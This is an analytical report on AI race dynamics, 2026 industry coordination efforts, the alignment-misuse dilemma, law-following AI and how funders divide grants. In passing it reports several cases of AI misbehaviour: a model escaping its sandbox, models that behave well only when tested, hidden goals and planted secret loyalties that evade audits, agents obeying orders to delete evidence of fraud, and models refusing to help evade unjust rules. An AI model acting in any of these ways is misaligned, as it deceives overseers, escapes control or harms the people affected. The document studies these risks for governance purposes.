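Narrowing the gap between rivals can raise or lower the shared risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only a little behind cuts corners, so the shared risk falls if it draws level. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),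 falling behind also led players to choose unsafe development.

Two models from 2026 deal directly with whether AI companies could slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. A firm at full speed advances by 1 a year, while safety knowledge advances by g, which is less than 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the yearly risk of disaster from being ahead of safety is a constant λ, two level firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing when:

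λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose two firms' profits grow by about 10% a year when both advance at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. Both firms are then better off slowing to the pace of safety once the risk exceeds about 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when the risk is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their best systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds.

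These firms restrain themselves without a government or a contract forcing them to. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, because each team chooses its level of safety only once. But the firms hold back only to protect their own profits, so a company that thinks the risk is small will race, whatever the risk to everyone else.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company could achieve alone. In this model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Each company bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of arriving earlier. A company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the total hazard by at least:

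Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A rule that binds all three companies removes the advantage of a head start and makes them take the whole danger into account, so delay is worthwhile at just 0.25%.

| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
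|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |

When one company restrains itself alone, the effect is only 27% as large as when a common rule imposes the same restraint on every company. The critical period runs from AI that automates the work of machine-learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months in the three-company race and 69 months under the common rule.

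These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows what would happen if companies raced that hard, but not whether they do. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers that chance to 3.8%.

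### Does safety always cost speed?

The 2013 result depends on a direct trade-off between safety and speed, which is realistic for some precautions, such as spending months testing a finished model for hidden goals. But customers also want systems that follow instructions, so some safety work makes a product more competitive. Some of the people Dewey consulted before his talk thought developers would solve alignment along the way, because it was so closely related to making AI effective. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach.

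A small change to the race model can represent both views. Suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by only k units, so the team's score is c − ks. To overtake the leader, the rival now has to set its safety d/k below the leader's instead of d below, and the leader can maintain safety of d/(ke). With d = 0.2 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, as halving the enmity did, and at k = 0.2 the chance falls to zero. Technical research that reduces how much safety slows a team can therefore reduce the harm from racing, even if the competitors remain as hostile as before.

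When safety improves, companies may use some of the gain to take more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that making the riskiest technologies safer can tempt states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided, offsetting or even reversing the improvement. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% leads racing companies to use 75% for capability research. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only from 75% to 54%.

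Competition also rewards only the safety that customers can see. A company whose system often misunderstands instructions will lose business, but a system that behaves well only while people are testing it might still sell well. For this most dangerous kind of misalignment, the trade-off is probably close to what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

The 2013 model also assumes that giving up the last 0.2 of safety gains a team as much speed as giving up the first 0.2. This is too pessimistic, because the most basic precautions often slow a team down very little, so even a desperate team might keep them. The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how likely a disaster is. Real developers disagree about this, and those who most underestimate the danger will cut the most corners and so have an advantage in the race.

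This argument assumes that slowing down makes AI safer. In Gan's model it does, because safety research continues during the delay. If researchers learned nothing in that time, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down.

### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to slow down, alone or together. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The decision fits the race models, since a company that pauses regardless of what its rivals do may fall behind them, but it may also have had other causes. In August OpenAI did slow down alone, pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a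 closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). This suggests that a frightening incident can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a time.

At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Such statements could help if the risk is in the range where either racing or restraint can last, because each company needs a reason to expect restraint from the others. But a company that planned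 to keep racing could easily make the same statements.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Competitors can be sued merely for appearing to coordinate, even though the suit does not show that such an agreement existed or would be illegal. That risk gives a cautious company a reason to avoid safety talks.

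Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Gan suggests that regulators distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

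Eleven days after the lawsuit, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan analyses. Each company agreed to internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Competitors could therefore agree on safety procedures when a government brought them together, but they did not agree to limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is the variable that matters most in Gan's model.

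An agreement on speed would require companies to show each other what they are doing, which is difficult while they compete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) evaluates how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. However, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how it divides its computing power, among other things, and planned to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have.

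On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026). Racing can damage a company's reputation, an effect that the models leave out. But the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Criticism of one company also does little to change its rivals' incentives.

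OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

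Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's loss figures, which laboratories rarely reveal. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also manipulate the measure, or stay under the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The exchange suggests that at least two leading rivals want an agreement and will reveal some secrets to get one. They don't yet have a measure that would stop them from competing in other ways.

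An agreement between American companies would not bind developers elsewhere. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" between nations. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal, and it does not list a limit on the speed of AI development. Disclosure and independent checks could still make it harder for states to hide their progress, and Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easier to maintain when progress is harder to hide.

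## When reducing one risk raises the other

Slowing a race can reduce both kinds of risk, since it gives researchers more time for alignment and gives rivals less reason to fear each other. Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other, and alignment may be one of them. A system that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to escape their control but is also a better tool for an operator who wants to seize power.

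### The alignment dilemma

Reducing the risk of misalignment may raise the risk of misuse, a problem Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the AGI alignment dilemma. Someone planning a dictatorship needs systems that will reliably follow a long plan, so success at alignment seems to make this kind of misuse possible.

Whether an aligned system endangers other people depends on its *alignment target*, the group whose goals it pursues. A system aligned to a company's leadership may harm everyone else, while one aligned to everyone whose interests matter morally leaves nobody outside the group to exploit. But anyone who can retrain a system can change its target, so an inclusive target may give little protection in practice.

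Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to take over but too unreliable to run a dictatorship. Or it might pose both risks, if it obeys well enough to carry out one devastating attack but could still turn on its operators later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system shares its operators' present goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which it adapts as those goals change. A system with only static alignment can become misaligned when its operators change their minds. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, but it also means the system will follow its operators even if they turn to crime.

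Alignment can still be worth pursuing, as a simple formula shows. Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds, t the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and m the chance that someone uses aligned AI to cause a catastrophe. Then:

total risk = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose, purely for illustration, that t is 20% and m is 5%.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of misuse | Total risk |
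|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

Better alignment nearly doubles the risk of misuse here but roughly halves the total risk. If m were larger than t, better alignment would raise the total. Halving m lowers the total by 1.25 percentage points in the first row and 2.25 in the second, so preventing misuse becomes more valuable as alignment improves. The formula leaves out partly aligned systems, which could cause either catastrophe.

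### Obedience, values and limits

How much a technique adds to misuse depends on what it changes and who can apply it. Training on human feedback makes models follow instructions more closely, which helps malicious users as well as honest ones. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method where a language model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

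Representation engineering gives finer control. Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken it, so the same procedure can make a model more honest or less. The procedure requires access to the model's inner workings, so for now only developers can use it, unless they publish the weights or someone steals them.

Many alignment researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction from outside. Operators can then repair a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but anyone who takes over the operators' role can also give the system new goals, including keeping that person in power.

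A system with values of its own might refuse to help people misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that AGI designed to resist misuse would usually succeed, but they doubt developers will want to build it, since few people want an assistant that resists instructions. A more serious problem is that a system able to resist a dictator could also resist engineers trying to correct its values. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that whether a system seizes power depends more on its corrigibility than on how good its values are, because power would help it pursue good goals too. Developers who give up some obedience in exchange for good values therefore need to be very sure that the values are good.

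Two other approaches may largely avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar conditions and against prompts designed to trick it. It does not give operators a new way to choose the system's goals, although it could make badly chosen goals harder to change. AI control research develops ways to monitor and restrict systems that may be misaligned, so it depends less on shaping their goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both promising, but they examined only a few techniques and describe their conclusions as speculative.

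### Why unreliable AI is a poor safeguard

80,000 Hours points out that fear of an AI system turning on its owner could deter a coup, so leaving AI unaligned might make one less likely. But the same unreliability would affect everyone who uses AI for honest purposes. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that a system its operator cannot control may break the law even when the operator wants it to behave lawfully. Unaligned systems are also much harder for a government to oversee.

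Even if alignment research stopped, AI systems would not be obviously unreliable, because customers want products that follow instructions and companies will fix the faults that everyone can see. The faults most likely to remain are hidden ones, which would not deter people plotting a coup if they did not know about them. Their attempted coup could then become an AI takeover.

The better response to the dilemma is to restrict what an obedient system will do for its operator. Those restrictions also require alignment techniques, because a developer must be able to shape a system's behaviour to make it refuse a criminal order.

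### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their boss. A henchman might obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. But it would still commit a crime that benefited its boss enough and was unlikely to be detected.

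They prefer legal limits to moral values chosen by a company. Elected legislatures make laws, the main sources are written down, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean, while there is no such procedure for moral values. In 2024 Google's image generator Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its own politics into its products. Legal limits don't eliminate such disputes, but they give people outside the company a way to win them.

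The case is strongest for AI that does the work of government officials. Suppose a prison warden punishes a prisoner by secretly withholding his medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue it, because it isn't a legal person. The state may also be immune from lawsuits, which would leave him with no remedy. The threat of losing a career or going to prison doesn't deter the system either. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test such agents before deploying them, instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

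Some models already refuse plainly criminal orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) ran each model ten times as an AI agent in a scenario where a chief executive tells it to delete evidence of fraud and violence.

| Model | Times it followed the illegal order |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok-4 | 5 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Nova 2, GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |

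The spread suggests that refusal depends heavily on how each company trains its models. But one scenario with an obvious crime is weak evidence of how models would respond to orders that come with a plausible legal excuse, and an official planning a coup would probably provide one.

### Hard cases for legal limits

An agent often has to act before anyone knows what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on an eccentric conclusion. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a president never come before a court. The prediction must also leave out facts irrelevant to legality, such as whether someone could bribe the judge or whether the president would grant a pardon.

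Another difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents have to accept these, a president could make an illegal order look legal. If agents can reject them, a law requiring law-following AI might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. Leaving the decision to the courts could let a single district judge change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

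A law-following system would also make it easier for a government to enforce cruel laws. Human officials sometimes quietly decline to enforce such laws, but a strictly obedient system would comply. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports a related problem with existing models, which refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

Even good laws are written with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

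More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records the worry that perfect compliance would change what laws do, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. Some participants feared that placing legal duties on AI systems would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Few disputed that the threat of a lawsuit would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

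Law-following AI would reduce strategic risk mainly by restoring some of the check that human officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. It would do little to constrain the developers who train the systems, because a developer who can teach a model to follow the law can also teach it to make an exception. The proposal therefore depends on someone outside the company being able to check for such exceptions.

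### Open release of models

In 2017 an audience member suggested to Dewey that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a bet on openness in AI research. Dewey denied this and said that openness looks attractive to someone who mainly fears that a small group will gain too much influence, while secrecy looks better to someone who fears that attack will be easier than defence, so that one hostile actor could do immense harm. He called this analysis shallow and wanted experts to work through particular scenarios in detail.

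Publishing a model's weights can both reduce and increase the risk of misalignment. Independent researchers with little money can study the model, including its inner workings, which may help them find and fix faults. But anyone with enough skill can also retrain the model, and the original developer can no longer ensure that people use it in an aligned form.

Open release gives terrorists a tool without safeguards, but it also reduces company leaders' exclusive control. Under Dewey's definitions, only misuse by the leaders clearly counts as strategic risk, so a funder that considered only his two categories might judge open release too favourably. Open release also does little to prevent a coup if companies publish older models and keep their best ones private.

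Developers have options between publishing the weights and keeping everything secret. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. This would reduce a would-be dictator's advantage without giving terrorists the weights, if the trusted bodies can keep them secure.

### One project instead of several

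A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it could do more safety work. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power might also lower other risks. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons, and if one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other.

But reaching a monopoly could be very dangerous, because countries and companies that expect one winner have more reason to gamble on unsafe systems or attack a rival before it is too late. 80,000 Hours also thinks that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce these risks without a monopoly, and it finds the overall effect unclear.

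*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines a smaller step, in which Western countries merge their efforts, probably with heavy involvement from the American government. This would end the race among Western companies, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. A larger American lead might make racing less urgent, or it might prompt China to speed up. One project might be easier to secure because there would be less to attack, but it might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. They recommend improving whatever arrangement emerges, whether one project or several.

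An international project would spread control among governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. If so, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the best feasible option, but warns that it could bring more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development.

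Someone can oppose a single AI project without wanting as many projects as possible. *AI centralization and the One Ring* sets out the dangers of centralisation but concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. The choice depends partly on whether a careless company seems more likely than a project that no one outside can restrain.

### Export controls on chips

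Export controls are meant to preserve a lead by denying rivals computing power. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

A longer lead over China improves safety only if American companies use the extra time for it. They still compete with each other, and chip controls on China don't change that. The controls may also make China more hostile or lead it to build up its own chip industry faster. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A policy that increased the lead by half but doubled the enmity would therefore make disaster more likely.

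The strategic effects of chip export controls are just as mixed. Longview Philanthropy wants democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian states in computing power, and the controls can help with that. But it also wants several allied democracies to share that computing power instead of leaving it in one country. Controls on China do not achieve this by themselves, and rules that made allies depend on American permission for chips could work against it. A state that sees its position worsening may also be more tempted to sabotage the leader or start a war.

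### A pause

When someone asked in 2017 whether AI development should be slowed, Dewey said funders had no good way to do it, because so much money was going into speeding it up. He also doubted that safety and capability were two separate technologies in a race, since a lot of safety research needs fairly capable systems to study. That objection is weaker now that researchers have much more capable models to work on, but a pause could still delay research on faults that appear only in the next generation of models.

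Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that slowing especially dangerous kinds of development would reduce both risks by giving regulators and other institutions more time to adapt. The benefit depends on who has to stop, because a pause that binds companies but exempts armies and intelligence agencies could leave a government with the best systems and no private rival. Without inspectors who can detect cheating, an international pause would give the least honest participant an advantage. Strong enforcement creates another problem, because a future leader might abuse an agency's power to shut down any data centre.

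| Policy | Misalignment risk | Strategic risk | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Lower if outsiders find faults; higher if users remove safeguards | Lower if it weakens exclusive control; little change if the best models stay private | Whether attack is easier than defence |
| One project | Lower if less competition leads to more safety work | Higher if its leaders face weak checks or rivals feel threatened | Who governs the project |
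| Export controls | Lower if the leader spends its lead on safety; higher if rivals cut corners to catch up | Lower if they restrain a dangerous state; higher if they provoke conflict or leave one country dominant | How the targeted state reacts |
| A pause | Lower if safety research continues | Lower if it binds everyone; higher if some are exempt or cheat | Whether inspectors can verify it |

None of these policies clearly reduces both risks in every case. A funder who supports one may therefore not know whether success would do good or harm, a problem called *sign uncertainty*.

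### How protection against one group can help another

Efforts to prevent power concentration can also backfire. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for their executives to seize power, but it may help officials who want to do so. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about the danger could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before someone else does, so it prefers work on defences such as audits to detailed descriptions of how a takeover might succeed.

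Longview asked grant applicants to consider whether their work could worsen other extreme risks, including those from power-seeking AI. For example, requiring several people to approve any change to a model would protect against hasty mistakes and secret retraining by executives, but it might also delay engineers who urgently need to correct a misbehaving model.

### Measures that may help with both

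Auditors checking a model for hidden goals look for much the same thing whether a person planted the goal or it arose during training. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggested that governments worried about coups might insist on many more alignment audits, which would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. The participant expected some other measures against coups to make AI takeover more likely.

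Evidence about how well audits work is less encouraging. In the experiment on secret loyalties described earlier, auditors who could not see inside the models mostly failed to find the loyalties. This favours audits with deeper access, but it does not show that they would succeed against a developer trying to hide something. Audits also have to consider who might misuse a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to consider misuse by its designers and by people who steal its weights, as well as by ordinary users.

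Information security protects a model's weights from thieves, who could retrain the model for their own purposes. It can also make it harder for an insider, or an AI system working inside the company, to tamper with training. Even the National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have had serious breaches, which shows both that security is needed and that it is difficult. Security raises strategic risk if a company uses it to justify secrecy. A company can protect its weights without hiding what it trains its models to do, and the people in charge of security also need oversight.

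Transparency about training would let outsiders check whose interests a model serves. 80,000 Hours wants companies to disclose their models' capabilities and intended behaviour, their safeguards, and how they use the models internally. But the disclosures most useful to outsiders can also help competitors. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report on its research for this reason. Giving that evidence to auditors who must keep it confidential would reduce the conflict, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

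Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call social changes "uniform improvements" if they reduce one risk without increasing the other. Many reduce both. Examples include independent risk assessments before release, clearer legal liability for harm, and checks on who is buying large amounts of computing power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such measures deserve more weight than narrow technical ones, because there is no clear reason to expect an assessment that reduces misuse to increase misalignment. Their argument is based on how these measures should work rather than on a record of prevented catastrophes. It is also weaker if one government controls all the assessments and can use them to favour companies that do what it wants.

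## Why funders treat the two separately

Funders divide their work on AI in two ways. They can sort it by the source of the harm, into misalignment and strategic risk, or by the kind of work they pay for, into technical research and governance. The two divisions overlap but don't coincide, and the second has shaped budgets more than the first. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking as "split in two", with one part for alignment and another, which he led, for governance. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.)

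It is tempting to assume that technical grants deal with misalignment and governance grants with strategic risk. But each kind of work can reduce each kind of risk:

| | Against misalignment | Against strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | Finding hidden goals that arose during training; keeping models reliable in unfamiliar conditions | Finding loyalties that someone planted; making models refuse illegal orders |
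| Governance work | Rules that require companies to test their models; outside audits; legal liability | Agreements between rival countries; oversight of how governments use AI |

Coefficient Giving wants its governance grants to help prevent both loss of control and deliberate misuse. One of the six areas it lists is technical and includes ways to test models, protect their weights and govern computing power. Longview Philanthropy's funding call on extreme power concentration also includes engineering problems. A computer scientist could therefore get a governance grant to work on misalignment, or be funded to write software that helps prevent power grabs.

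The division by kind of work took several years to form, and Muehlhauser recalled that it was less clear in 2015. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he listed 37 grants that the organisation had made at least partly for governance, and guessed what share of each grant went to it. By his guesses, only one of the five grants from 2015 and 2016 was more than 90% for governance, compared with 14 of the 17 from 2020. Many of the other grants supported institutes that did several kinds of work. Muehlhauser added that his guesses had no official role in budgeting.

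Funders' reasons for separating the work don't all support the same division. Funders have a reason to separate technical work from governance work if the two kinds of proposal need different experts to judge them. But if few people are working on a particular danger, that is a reason to give it its own programme, whatever kind of work it needs.

### Where the experts were

In 2017 Dewey gave a practical reason for handling the two fields differently. People with the skills for alignment research already worked in university departments of AI and machine learning, so money could have a direct effect. A research field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, but a funder can pay for all of them. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to the computer scientists Stuart Russell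 in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and their co-investigators. It also hoped to start a fellowship for PhD students. Dewey thought this was among the best approaches even if transformative AI arrived soon, because such students already had many of the skills needed.

Building a field for strategy was much harder. Dewey wanted people who understood geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology, and who also knew enough machine learning to follow developers' forecasts. He knew of no "natural academic field or home" for them, and said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". Open Philanthropy was funding the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, making a few experimental grants to academics and others, and talking to government groups, think tanks and companies to see who might do useful work.

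Dewey also thought in terms of fields because he could measure their growth. Nobody can test several approaches to the long-term future of civilisation and keep the one that works best, so he planned to track the fields' growth instead, though he was not certain that growth was the right aim. Separate programmes make this tracking easier, because rapid growth in alignment research could otherwise hide a lack of progress in strategy.

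The lack of an academic home is a much weaker reason today. By 2020, Muehlhauser could list grants to specialist groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient Giving's governance call lists fellowships, courses and visiting posts as examples of training it could fund, and several already existed when the call came out.

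The two fields still require different skills. Someone who can tell whether an experiment on neural networks is sound may be unable to tell whether a draft law would survive in court. People who can make such judgments are also scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving's AI teams reported that most of the money philanthropists hope to spend depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. This shortage could be a reason either to separate the programmes or to combine them. Specialists judge proposals in their own field better, but a few people divided among narrow programmes can't easily help each other when one programme gets too many applications.

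### Not knowing whether success would help

Muehlhauser's 2020 post gives a reason that applies mainly to governance: uncertainty about whether an intervention will help or harm (sign uncertainty). For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI progress might grow economies and so make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

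Muehlhauser illustrated the cost of this uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

expected benefit = (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units

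Each unit now costs $50,000, although the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. The same calculation for other chances of harm gives:

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | No expected benefit at any price |

A funder willing to pay at most $40,000 per unit would make the grant if the chance of harm were 10% but not if it were 20%. Open Philanthropy set a similar minimum for the good it hoped to do per dollar, and Muehlhauser explained that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether the work would help or harm) often pushed a goal below it. Open Philanthropy expected many of its grants to fail and hoped a few big successes would make up for them. That approach works much better when failed grants achieve nothing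 than when they do damage.

Research that reveals whether a goal is helpful or harmful can therefore be very valuable. If a perfect study could identify every harmful case in advance, the funder would cancel the second grant 20% of the time, keep the full 40 units of expected benefit, and spend $800,000 on average instead of $1 million. The funder could pay up to $1.2 million for the study and still get each unit for no more than $50,000. No real study is that good, but the example helps explain why Muehlhauser's programme put so much money into research on which goals to pursue. The programme also funded training and advice, partly because experts can be useful whichever goals turn out to be right.

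Governance grants can still do an enormous amount of good. Muehlhauser's example is from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger, and its report persuaded Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to introduce legislation to fund securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser did not suggest that AI presents the same kind of problem. One important difference is that few people in Washington would have doubted that keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists was a good goal.

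Muehlhauser found sign uncertainty more often in governance than in technical alignment, though he did not think alignment grants were free of it. In 2017, Dewey had been less worried about alignment grants. If the worst outcome was that a new field of researchers found alignment easier than expected, he said, "that seems pretty good". But worse outcomes are possible. In the same talk, Dewey praised a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper on training AI systems with human feedback. Companies later used this technique to turn language models into commercial chatbots, which improved the models' behaviour but also gave companies more to compete over. Better alignment can also make AI more useful to someone planning a coup. Sign uncertainty is still a good reason to examine policy grants closely, but policy and technical grants now look less different in this respect than they did in 2017.

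### How far experts agree about goals

Sign uncertainty matters more when experts disagree about which goals are worth pursuing. In 2021, after spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in longtermist AI governance, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. There might have been less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more experienced people and therefore more views. He thought agreement, or at least clarity, had been easier to reach in pandemic prevention, another of Open Philanthropy's causes.

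He described three bottlenecks that made one another worse. Few people shared the funder's longtermist outlook (he guessed a few thousand worldwide), and fewer had the skills for governance work. Open Philanthropy could have paid other people to pursue good goals, but it did not know which goals were good. It could have paid them to find out, but it was hard to design a research project that would answer the question if the researchers were not thinking about the distant future.

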